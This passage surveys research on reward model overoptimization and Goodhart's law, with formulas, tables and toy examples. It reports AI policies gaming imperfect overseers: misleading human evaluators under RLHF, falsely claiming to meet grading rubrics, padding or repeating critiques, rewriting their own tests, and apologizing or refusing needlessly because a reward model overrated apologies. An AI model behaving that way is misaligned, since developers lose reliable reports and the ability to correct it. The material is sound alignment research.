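For their main experiments, Gao and colleagues used a policy with 1.2 billion parameters and trained each proxy on 90,000 comparisons. They then increased the optimization pressure with either best-of-n or reinforcement learning. The proxy and gold rewards both rose at first, but past a certain point the gold reward fell while the proxy reward kept rising. They called this *overoptimization*.

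Two formulas fit the gold reward R, which starts at 0 and is measured in standard deviations of the gold model's scores. In both, d is the square root of the policy's KL divergence from the starting policy:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The values of α and β come from fitting the curve to the data and differ between proxies. Roughly, α describes how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β describes how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

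The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gold reward peaks at 1.25 standard deviations with about 1,400 candidates. It is still 1.16 with 60,000 candidates and returns to zero only at about 200 billion. A developer who overshoots the peak with best-of-n therefore loses little at any practical n.

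Reinforcement learning leaves much less room for error. Its curve returns to zero at about 2.7 times the value of d at its peak. In these experiments, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. A run that peaked after 1,000 steps would lose its entire gain by about step 2,700, if the formula still held that far out.

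Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold reward fell less steeply. With reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for proxies of every size, so a larger proxy helped mostly by delaying the downturn. More data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the proxies substantially, while training four times on the same comparisons brought no improvement.

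A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold reward than the smaller policy and gained less from optimization, but the gold rewards of both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold rewards was about the same. This is slight evidence against the worry that a more capable policy will find more of an overseer's errors, but it comes from only two sizes of policy, and Gao and colleagues thought that neither was capable of deliberately manipulating its reward model.

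One of their sample prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, a proxy with 12 million parameters gave its highest score to a sponge. Out of 100, it gave its highest score to a tornado full of sharp debris. The proxy reward rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold reward fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Rewards on single prompts vary erratically like this, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts.

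### Methods without a separate reward model

Some popular training methods skip the reward model and adjust the policy directly on people's comparisons. The best known is direct preference optimization, or DPO. It relies on the fact, from the previous section, that the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(λr), then rescales. Any policy therefore implies a reward for every response, equal to (1/λ) times the logarithm of the factor by which training has changed its probability, up to a constant that cancels in comparisons. DPO adjusts the policy until these implied rewards fit the choices people made.

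In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall with DPO and two similar methods, IPO and SLiC, even though none of them uses a separate overseer. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven strengths of the KL penalty. In place of a gold reward, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to one written by a person.

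With a weak penalty, the largest models usually did best after a quarter of the training data and then got worse. The smallest model got worse almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline when trained with IPO. Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results well, but a simple quadratic in d fitted them about as well. Because the methods tend to produce long answers, Rafailov and colleagues also corrected for length, but the decline remained.

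Their explanation is that comparisons provide too little information about responses that nobody compared. Suppose there are three possible answers, A, B and C. One rater prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has looked at C. DPO's training objective only requires A and B to be equally likely. A policy that gives each of them half the time satisfies it perfectly, and so does a policy that always answers C. Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of possible responses, so a great many policies can satisfy the objective while favoring responses outside the data. In a small artificial task with a single comparison, all three methods gave substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

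These results extend premise 3 to training without a separate reward model, because the policy then contains an implied reward with errors of its own.

### What more comparisons buy

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean formula for the effect of more data, but Aouad and colleagues derived one and tested it. In their formula, the largest gain in gold reward grows with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy.

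The derivation imagines a pool of responses whose gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response is a suitable candidate for a given prompt with probability p, so p describes how far comparisons collected for one prompt help with another. A policy with KL divergence K from its starting point can then gain at most

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

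The limit from K is the one given in the previous section. The limit from M follows in three steps:

1. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses.
2. The data carry no information about any other response, so choosing one gains nothing on average.
3. The policy can therefore gain only by choosing well among the compared responses that suit the prompt. On average there are at most 2pM of these, and the best of N normal draws exceeds the mean by at most about σ√(2 log N).

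A simple procedure comes close to this limit. Developers compare every pair among √(2M) responses, which takes about M comparisons and gives a complete ranking, and then choose the highest-ranked response that suits the prompt. With 300,000 comparisons, they can rank about 775 responses. The logarithm of √(2M) is half the logarithm of 2M, so when p is 1 and M is large, the procedure gains at least about 70% of the maximum.

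The table shows the limit from M in the most favourable case, p = 1, where every compared response suits every prompt.

| Comparisons M | Maximum gain | Added by the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 3.8σ | – |
| 6,000 | 4.3σ | 0.57σ |
| 60,000 | 4.8σ | 0.50σ |
| 600,000 | 5.3σ | 0.45σ |
| 6,000,000 | 5.7σ | 0.42σ |

Collecting ten times as many comparisons raises the maximum by 15% when starting from 600 and by 8% when starting from 600,000. Doubling √(log M) requires raising M to the fourth power, so a developer who started with 600 comparisons would need about 130 billion. Developers can also use the law to decide how much optimization their data can support, since K should be about log(pM). With ten times as many comparisons, they can apply 2.3 more nats of optimization, which in best-of-n means about ten times as many candidates.

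To test the law, Aouad and colleagues trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, with 300 comparisons per prompt. The smallest dataset therefore covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more comparisons from the effect of more prompts. They then drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts from a 4-billion-parameter policy, ran best-of-n with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold reward each proxy reached at any n.

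For the smallest proxy, with 0.6 billion parameters, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks. A line in √M explained 80%, and a line in M explained 57%. The law fitted about as well for proxies with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, at 98.9% and 97.2%. It also held when Aouad and colleagues replaced best-of-n with an idealized form of reinforcement learning that reweights the 8,192 responses by e^(λ × proxy reward). When they drew the labels at random from the Bradley–Terry model, which changed a third of them, the fit got slightly worse but still explained about 95% or more of the variation.

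These results clearly rule out gains that grow in proportion to M or √M. They distinguish less clearly between log M and √(log M), because a line in log M explained 99.0% of the variation for the smallest proxy, practically as much as √(log M). Without label noise, √(log M) fit the larger proxies better. If gains grew with log M instead, each tenfold increase in M would add the same amount rather than a shrinking one, which would matter to a developer planning a dataset far larger than 300,000 comparisons.

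The experiment also supports the shape of the law better than its constants. Best-of-8,192 has a KL divergence of 8.0 nats. If p were 1, the limit from K would apply from about 1,500 comparisons onward, and more data would not help. But the peaks kept rising up to 300,000 comparisons. Either comparisons on one prompt provide little information about other prompts, or reward models learn much less from each comparison than an ideal learner would.

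Aouad and colleagues found the best n for each proxy by looking at the gold reward, which no developer can see. A developer who has to guess the best n will do worse than these figures suggest.

The theory doesn't predict how steeply the gold reward falls after its peak, and in the proof it never falls. The proof's proxy scores each response by its expected gold reward given the comparisons, so a response that nobody compared gets an average score. For any policy that chooses by this proxy, the expected gold reward equals the expected proxy reward, so more optimization can stop helping but can't do harm. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes reward hacking as the inevitable result of optimizing under information bottlenecks. The proof is a counterexample to the strongest reading of that claim, since its proxy has very limited information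 and is still safe to optimize. Real reward models are dangerous to optimize because, besides having limited information, they give high scores to unfamiliar responses.

### A reward model that overrated apologies

Errors of this kind can be very simple. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. During reinforcement learning, the policy began to apologize persistently, its rewards inflated, and training collapsed.

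A reward model may learn this from refusals. When a user asks for something dangerous, people often prefer a response that begins with an apology and declines. A reward model that sees many such comparisons may learn to reward the apology whether or not the request was dangerous. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) includes such a response among its examples of hacking. The response first apologizes for being unable to give advice on self-harm, then gives ordinary tips for managing stress, and is labeled "overly cautious".

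The habit could spread under the algorithm that Huang, Xia and colleagues used as their main baseline. The policy generates several responses to each prompt, and training compares each response's reward with the average of the others. Suppose one response out of eight contains an apology and scores one point higher than the others because of it. Training then makes that response more likely, with a weight of 1, and each of the others less likely, with a weight of 1/7. Once all eight contain an apology, the extra point cancels out, and the scores do nothing to make apologies less likely.

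This resembles the imagined overseer that gave a point for each harmless-looking feature. An apology takes only a few words, works with any prompt, and already appears in some of the base policy's responses, so finding it doesn't require billions of samples.

Errors in reward models are also common. The unmodified reward model in the same paper chose the preferred response in 72.3% of 1,024 test pairs from a preference dataset. Some of the remaining 28% probably reflects disputable labels, but 28% is far above the one-in-a-million error rates at which the bounds on best-of-n become reassuring.

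### What gold models leave out

The gold model can be wrong too. In the riddle about holes and water, best-of-30,000 selected an answer that described a pothole as a structural weakness that lets water in and damages passing vehicles. The gold model scored this answer at 0.55 and the correct answer, a sponge, at 0.48. If those scores are taken as the truth, the change from sponge to pothole counts as an improvement.

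If the proxy and the gold model share an error, the experiment can't detect it. Gao and colleagues raised this concern, noting that reward models may correlate substantially with one another. Their proxies and gold model all had the GPT-3 architecture. Aouad and colleagues used a gold model from the Llama family and proxies from the Qwen family, which makes shared errors less likely but doesn't rule them out. In both experiments, the gap between a proxy and what people want could be larger than the measured gap.

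The proxies also stay fixed while the policy moves away from the responses they were trained on. Many developers instead collect new comparisons during training or combine several reward models, so results with a fixed proxy describe ordinary training without these precautions.

Finally, each task consists of one prompt and one response, and the result is an average score. An average over 128 prompts can show that answers got worse, but not whether one response in a million would do serious damage. Single-response tasks also leave out everything an agent might do over hundreds of steps, such as changing files that later affect its score. The experiments therefore strongly support premise 3 for ordinary losses of quality but provide almost no evidence about catastrophes.

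### Human evaluators before and after training

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward model imitates human overseers, so it matters whether training against it also produces outputs that mislead people. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on two tasks with known answers in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*.

In the first task, a model answered two-option questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens (words or word fragments) and argued for its choices. The evaluators, 35 people hired online, had three minutes to decide which option was right. Wen and colleagues trained the model on two rewards, one from a reward model fitted to people's judgments of such arguments and one from a general reward model fitted to preferences between chatbots.

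In the second task, the model wrote Python programs, and ten students had ten minutes to test each one. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. Each problem came with about 34 tests, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all of them. Wen and colleagues imitated the evaluators by rewarding the model for passing the two easiest.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
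|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

Training barely changed how often the outputs were correct, but evaluators approved more of them. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a different mix of questions doesn't explain the result. With the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time after training, which is worse than chance. The trained models supported wrong answers with invented or selective evidence. Their programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the common mistakes that people check for.

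In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll re-examined the code and found serious problems. During training, the software cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward models received none of the story. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training with the general reward model, the trained model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

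They then gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and they found no reward hacking. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose, so the older model or the lack of reasoning must also have contributed to the original result.

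According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen's team replied that they limited the reward models' information by design, since human judges in earlier work had not seen the whole story either. Those judges, however, had other aids for checking an argument. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, the task-specific training or the programming experiment, but they found that the software had cut off about 30% of the programming problems and that a tight limit on answer length may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. They accept that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead people, and doubt only that this study shows how strong the effect is in normal training.

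The numbers for question answering are thus poor evidence about ordinary RLHF, but the two studies together are still useful evidence about premise 3. In the original set-up, the policy couldn't become more accurate, so it could raise its reward only by arguing more persuasively. In the corrected set-up, the policy could find the right answer and the reward model could recognize it, and the same kind of training made the policy more accurate. How much an overseer's errors matter therefore depends partly on whether the policy can score well by being right.

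That is reassuring for tasks that both the policy and the overseer can handle, but on the tasks debate is meant for, the overseer is more like the reward model that had no access to the story.

### Judge models and test suites

Developers now often have a language model grade responses against a rubric, a written list of what a good answer should contain. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports that when reinforcement learning used such a judge, the policy's responses increasingly claimed to satisfy the rubric even when they lacked the derivation or explanation the prompt asked for. The judge could still score these responses highly.

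To measure the effect, the researchers regraded responses from different stages of training under stricter rules. For each rubric item, the judge had to quote the passage that satisfied it. The response lost credit if the quotation was missing, was only a heading, or asked for an answer without giving one. In the original grading, all the responses to a prompt often got full marks. When that happens, the rubric score doesn't reward a response with a real derivation more than one that only announces it, just as the scores in the apology example stop affecting training once every response apologizes.

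Similar failures occur when the model being trained is meant to be an overseer. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trained a reward model to write critiques of responses and rewarded it when its critiques resembled those written by people. It first measured resemblance by recall, the share of the human critic's points that also appear in the model's critique. If the human critic made two points, a model that makes twenty has a good chance of covering both. The model learned to write far too many critiques, and its benchmark results got worse while its training reward rose.

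The researchers switched to a measure that also counts irrelevant points against the model. This dealt with the error that training had just exposed but left another, which appeared after longer training, when the model began repeating identical critiques. Repetition can raise the score if the measure counts every copy as a match. If a model makes one good point and one bad one, half its points are good, but if it makes the good point nine times, nine of its ten points are good. The reward for critiques rose, while the reward for reaching the right verdict fell. To deal with the repetition, the researchers told the judge to check for repeated arguments first.

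Automatic tests seem harder to fool, because a program either passes or fails, but they are narrow. Wang and colleagues point out that a checker that looks only at the final answer to a mathematics problem gives the same score to a careful derivation and a lucky guess with invented reasoning. Wen's programming experiment is another clear example. The two easiest tests agreed with human evaluators almost as well as the evaluators agreed with one another (a correlation of 0.59 against 0.63), so they looked like a good overseer by the usual standard of agreement with people. Yet training on them barely increased the share of programs that passed all the tests.

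Models that work as agents may be able to read or change the tests. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) studies what happens when training rewards misbehaviour. In some of its coding tasks, the model fixes bugs in real Python repositories. In others, it solves contest-style problems with the tests in plain view, and in some cases it can rewrite those tests. Each attempt allows up to 32 tool calls. One run that rewarded hacking damaged the model so badly that its separate reasoning disappeared on most turns and only 11% of its answers to one set of test questions were usable. This shows that the damage can go well beyond the tests, but because the researchers rewarded hacking on purpose, it doesn't show how often ordinary training leads to hacking.

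An overseer made of tests that the policy can edit is less like a hash function than any fixed reward model is. Finding a collision in SHA-256 doesn't change the function, but a policy that rewrites its tests replaces the overseer with one that can accept any output.

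## Which errors become harmful under strong optimization

Optimizing against imperfect overseers has led to very different results. In the best-of-n experiments by Gao and colleagues, the gold reward fell only slowly after its peak, but training collapsed in a case where the reward model overrated apologies. Search could find errors in both overseers, so premise 3 needs a way to distinguish errors that do serious harm from those that do little.

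Theories of this kind are named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. Some theorems describe measures that remain good targets however hard one optimizes them, so the popular version of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, is too strong.

### Four variants of Goodhart's law

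Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which a score can come apart from its goal.

*Regressional* Goodhart is selection for noise. Suppose a grader's score for an essay is its quality plus an independent random error, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. An essay that scores 4 points above the mean is, on average, only 2 points above it in quality, because half the variation in scores is error. The grader overrates the essay it selects, but that essay is still good, and stricter selection gives a better one. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), it is also the easiest form of Goodhart to correct for, since Bayes' rule gives the right discount for a high score.

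*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimization selects cases unlike those in which the score worked. For example, a reward model fitted to answers of up to 300 words may have learned, correctly, that longer answers in this range are better. This may no longer hold if the policy starts writing 3,000-word answers. Such failures are harder to anticipate than noise because the relationship between score and quality can change sharply.

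In *causal* Goodhart, training changes a feature that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to reward length, but a policy that pads its answers doesn't make them more informative.

*Adversarial* Goodhart involves an agent with its own goals. For example, if a judge never opens cited sources, a policy whose goal is to get a false claim accepted could exploit this by inventing a source.

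Of the four variants of Goodhart's law, only the adversarial one requires an adversary. Selection alone can produce the regressional and extremal variants, so best-of-n can cause both. The causal variant requires only that a person or algorithm intervene on the wrong feature. The four variants explain how errors arise, but not how much gold reward a developer could lose.

### Proxies that never reverse a ranking

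*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) sets a very strict standard for a safe proxy. It calls a proxy reward *hackable* if the proxy and the gold reward rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and raising the proxy reward can never lower the gold reward.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each clean room at one point. If the proxy gives a point each for the attic and the bedroom and ignores the kitchen, it never ranks a worse set of rooms above a better one, though it sometimes gives equal scores to sets that the owner values differently. If the proxy counts only the attic, it is hackable, because a robot that cleans just the attic outscores one that cleans the other two rooms, even though the owner prefers the other two rooms clean.

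Even the proxy that ignores only the kitchen becomes hackable once the robot can act at random. A robot that always cleans only the attic has a proxy reward of 1 and a gold reward of 1. One that always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the attic 90% of the time, has an expected proxy reward of 0.9 and an expected gold reward of 1.9.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this problem is general. If policies may choose their actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the gold reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. The reason is geometric:

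1. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. If each policy is a point with these frequencies as coordinates, each reward rises steadily in one direction.
2. Unless the proxy and gold rewards rise in the same direction, there is some direction in which the proxy reward rises and the gold reward falls.
3. The set of all random policies has room to move a little in every direction from some point, so it contains two policies that the rewards rank differently.

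Considering only policies with nearly the best proxy reward doesn't help, because that set also leaves room for policies to vary. A finite list of policies may not leave that room, and under certain conditions such a list has an unhackable proxy that differs from the gold reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects those conditions, since the result fails if all the policies lie on a line. The paper also proves an impossibility result for agents that plan with an imperfect model of their environment, but finds no similar guarantee for finite lists in that setting.

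So practically every real overseer is hackable, but the definition doesn't depend on how much harm the ranking errors do. An overseer that makes only small errors is almost certainly hackable, yet by the 2e bound, optimizing it does little harm. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is conservative. They also cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who built faulty proxies for nine settings and found that optimizing them led to reward hacking in five. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) call the standard clearly too restrictive, and count a policy as hacking only if it beats a chosen reference policy on the proxy reward but does worse on the gold reward.

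### Features that the overseer leaves out

An overseer that omits something important can cause much larger losses. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) consider an agent with limited resources and a proxy that includes only some of the features of the world its designers care about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell derive conditions under which optimizing any such proxy indefinitely makes the gold reward arbitrarily low. Skalse and colleagues say the result applies only to environments where each extra unit of a feature adds less value than the last and requires giving up more of the others.

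The loss arises even with constant costs. Suppose a coding agent divides ten hours between new features and security. The gold reward is log f + log s, where f and s are the hours spent on each, and the overseer scores only the features.

| Hours on features | Hours on security | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.2 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.2 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.3 |
| 9.9999 | 0.0001 | −6.9 |

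At first, moving time to features improves the software by both standards. Later, each tiny gain in features means giving up a lot of security. Because the proxy omits security, the agent has no reason to stop moving time to features.

The harm depends on how much a shortage lowers the gold reward. If the gold reward were √f + √s instead, spending all ten hours on features would reduce it from 4.2 at the start to 3.2. Developers would lose about a quarter of the value, and more optimization could not lower it further. An omission is therefore catastrophic only if people cannot do without what was omitted and the agent can use it up.

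A small reward for the wrong thing can also do a lot of damage when a task lasts a long time. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent gets a large reward for reaching its final goal and then spends a very long time in an ordinary state. The proxy also gives a small reward for an intermediate goal that is useful only as a step towards the final one. Suppose the final goal is worth 100 points and can be reached once every 100 days, while the proxy gives 5 points for each day at the intermediate goal. An agent that keeps reaching the final goal averages about 1 point a day, so it gets more proxy reward by staying at the intermediate goal forever, where its gold reward is zero.

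This is consistent with the 2e bound. The error of 5 points is small compared with the final reward of 100 but large compared with the best possible average of 1 point a day, so the bound of 10 allows the agent to miss all of the available reward. Developers who want to use the bound for long tasks have to compare errors with what a good policy earns on average.

### Where the gold reward starts to fall

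Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2023) use the same geometry in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* to study how optimizing a proxy goes wrong. Policies are represented by points in a polytope, a solid with flat faces, and each corner represents a policy that never acts at random. Each reward rises steadily in one direction across the solid, so finding the best policy means finding the corner farthest in that direction.

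Suppose an agent in customer support divides each hour between fixing problems, sending friendly messages and doing nothing. An hour of fixing problems has a gold reward of 2 and a proxy reward of 1, while an hour of messages has a gold reward of 1 and a proxy reward of 2. The agent starts out idle, and training moves it in the direction that raises the proxy reward fastest, so it adds two minutes of messages for each minute of fixing problems.

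Both rewards rise until the agent has filled the hour, with 20 minutes spent fixing problems and 40 sending messages. The proxy reward is then 1.67 and the gold reward 1.33. After that, the agent can raise its proxy reward only by spending less time fixing problems and more time sending messages. When it spends the whole hour sending messages, the proxy reward reaches 2 and the gold reward falls to 1.

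At first, the proxy and gold rewards rise in similar enough directions that training on the proxy also raises the gold reward. The gold reward starts to fall exactly where the policy reaches a limit and training has to change direction. Once the hour is full, training can follow only the part of the proxy's direction that stays within the hour, and that part lowers the gold reward. This is one reason stopping early can help.

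Reaching a limit doesn't always make the gold reward fall. If the gold reward were 1 for an hour of repairs and 1.5 for an hour of messages, the proxy would still exaggerate the value of messages, but the gold reward would keep rising to its maximum of 1.5. An overseer can misjudge how much better one activity is without causing any loss, as long as it is right about which of the remaining trades are improvements.

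### Rare errors of enormous size

The size of the rarest errors also matters. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the proxy reward as the gold reward plus an error. In this model, whether a KL penalty protects the gold reward depends on the error's *tail*, the probability that the error exceeds a very large value. A tail is heavy if this probability shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve as the value grows, and light otherwise, as in a normal distribution.

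If a proxy reward is heavy-tailed, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy. The proof constructs a policy that behaves almost exactly like the base policy but on rare occasions produces an output with an extremely high proxy reward.

For example, suppose the error exceeds t with probability 1/t² for every t above 1. Outputs with errors above t then have an average error of 2t. If a policy produces these outputs with probability 10/t, they add about 20 points to its average proxy reward, whatever t is.

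| Error above | Base policy's probability | New policy's probability | Added proxy reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1% | 20 | 0.08 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 billion | 0.01% | 20 | 0.001 |
| 10,000,000 | 1 in 100 trillion | 0.0001% | 20 | 0.00002 |

The same gain takes much more optimization when the error has a light tail. Adding 20 points would take at least 17 nats if the error exceeded t with probability e^−t, and 200 nats if the error were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.

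Kwa and colleagues call the heavy-tailed result "catastrophic Goodhart", but it describes training that achieves nothing rather than training that causes a disaster. The new policy acts like the base policy nearly all the time, so its gold reward ends up no higher than the base policy's.

Their theorem for light tails is much more encouraging. If the error is independent of the gold reward, both have light tails, and the gold reward has no upper limit, then loosening the KL penalty makes the expected gold reward grow without limit. This is because the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty contains the factor e^(λr). When r is the gold reward plus an error, this factor splits into one for the gold reward and one for the error. If the error is independent of the gold reward, its factor doesn't affect the distribution of gold rewards.

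Suppose the gold reward and the error are both normally distributed, with standard deviations of 1 and 2. At λ = 3, the gold reward rises by 3 points and the error by 12. Error accounts for four-fifths of the proxy's improvement, but the gold reward is still as high as it would be with a perfect overseer at the same λ, though the KL divergence is larger. This calculation fails if the error is heavy-tailed, because the average of e^(λ × error) is then infinite.

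Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's rewards were approximately normal across 16,000 responses generated by a language model, but its rewards for random token strings were harder to classify. They also searched directly for strings with very high rewards. Using the best one 1% of the time would have added 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03, so it was useless for a strategy that exploits heavy tails.

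That is fairly good evidence against heavy tails in those two models, but a sample of 16,000 responses provides little evidence about errors that occur once in a billion. The theorem about heavy tails also shows only that bad policies exist, and training might never find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the proxy reward and the KL divergence grow together. They are more concerned that the encouraging theorem assumes independence, which real errors probably violate.

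### Errors that depend on quality

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguished a weak form of the law, where too much optimization is useless, from a strong form, where it is harmful. Like Kwa's team, they found that the tail of the error determines which form applies. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extended this work to errors that depend on the gold reward.

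They first let the two be jointly normal and select outputs with a proxy reward above some high threshold m. If the gold reward has variance a, the error has variance b and their covariance is c, the average gold reward of the selected outputs is about

m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

With a = 4, b = 1 and no covariance, this is 0.8m. With a covariance of 1, so that the overseer exaggerates the quality of good answers, it is 0.71m. In both cases, outputs keep improving without limit as the threshold rises. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this benign because the score only gets worse at distinguishing among the selected outputs, where its correlation with the gold reward approaches zero.

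Their result depends on the assumption that the gold reward varies more than the error. If a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the average gold reward is −0.25m, so stricter selection gives worse outputs. But this overseer's scores would also correlate negatively with quality on ordinary responses, and a developer could discover this by checking a modest sample. Under a joint normal distribution, ordinary responses are a reliable guide to extreme ones. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, describes human-feedback training as the same e^(λr) reweighting, and likewise concludes that it improves outputs when the reward is well aligned with quality and can amplify the error when it isn't.

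The second case of Majka and El-Mhamdi is far worse because the gold reward goes to its minimum instead of returning to the base policy's level. The gold reward is never negative and averages 1, while the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest for the worst outputs. In one version, the error exceeds t with probability 1/t², as in the earlier example. Selecting outputs with a proxy reward above 10 then gives an average gold reward of roughly 0.01, and raising the threshold to 100 lowers it to about 0.0001.

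A somewhat lighter tail makes the outcome worse in this example. If the error exceeds t with probability 1/t³, the average gold reward at a threshold of 10 is about 0.001. Very large errors are rarer, but they occur only on even worse outputs. Developers therefore need to know which outputs receive large errors, as well as how often the overseer makes them.

### How much information a safe proxy needs

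Marklund and colleagues ask how much designers would have to tell an extremely capable agent to make its objective safe. The objective is *consequentialist*, which means it scores outcomes and ignores how the agent brought them about. The agent knows its environment and finds the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

They define a catastrophe as any performance below a threshold that designers set between two reference values. The *contemporary value* is the best expected gold reward of a policy chosen with no information about the environment or people's preferences. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network would fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The *primordial value* is the best expected gold reward from having the capable agent maximize a reward function that contains no such information. For example, a superintelligent robot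 with an arbitrary goal might rearrange the world into something unrecognizable.

Let v be the threshold, and let q be the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the gold reward that such an agent achieves. Rewards run from −1 to 1, with v and q between 0 and 1. Avoiding catastrophe then requires the proxy to contain at least

(1/α) × [ v log(v/q) + (1 − v) log((1 − v)/(1 − q)) ]

bits of information about the gold reward, with logarithms to base 2. The bracket is a KL divergence, and reflects how hard it is to single out a safe outcome. The number α is the highest expected attainability of any outcome, which is the probability that a capable agent aiming for that outcome would succeed, averaged over the environments it might face.

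If v = 0.5 and q = 0.001, the bracket is about 4 bits. If no outcome has an expected attainability above one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 4 billion bits. A person's choice between two responses provides at most one bit, so designers who relied only on such comparisons would need at least 4 billion.

A toy case shows why the two factors multiply. Suppose one outcome in 1,000 is safe. Every outcome also has a random label from 1 to 1,000, and the environment makes only the outcomes with one particular label attainable, so each outcome has a one in 1,000 chance of being attainable. The designers have to choose the proxy before anyone knows which label makes an outcome attainable.

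Whatever the label turns out to be, the agent picks the attainable outcome with the highest proxy reward. Raising the chance that this outcome is safe from 0.1% to 50% takes about 4 bits of information for a typical label. Information about outcomes with one label doesn't help with the others, so the designers in effect have to plan separately for each of the 1,000 labels, and the proxy needs around 4,000 bits in total.

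Marklund and colleagues expect a list of safe outcomes to be enormous in practice. For a coding agent, an outcome includes all its future prompts, data and logs, so specifying one safe outcome might take terabytes, and the list might have to include millions or billions of them. A reward model with 7 billion 16-bit parameters holds only 14 gigabytes. Designers can forbid a particular failure, such as loosening a power grid's safety thresholds, once they have thought of it, but there are too many possible failures to list.

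### The assumption that rewards are independent

The theorem assumes that the gold rewards of different outcomes are independent, so knowing that one outcome is good would tell us nothing about another that differs by a single line in a log file. Real preferences don't have this independence, and reward models are useful because they generalize.

Marklund and colleagues relax the assumption by dividing outcomes into groups. Outcomes in the same group have the same reward, and rewards in different groups remain independent. The same bound holds, except that α is now the probability of reaching some outcome in a group. They argue that the change makes little difference in an environment without randomness if the outcomes in a group are all attainable or all unattainable. Reaching the group is then exactly as hard as reaching any one of its members.

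That condition excludes the cases in which generalization would help most. One example is the group of all outcomes in which the power grid keeps running. It includes outcomes with every kind of weather, and the agent can't choose the weather, so in any given environment some are attainable and others aren't. If a group contains 1,000 outcomes, each with an independent one in 1,000 chance of being attainable, the chance that at least one is attainable is 63%. The factor 1/α then falls from 1,000 to 1.6, and a long list of contingency plans becomes almost unnecessary.

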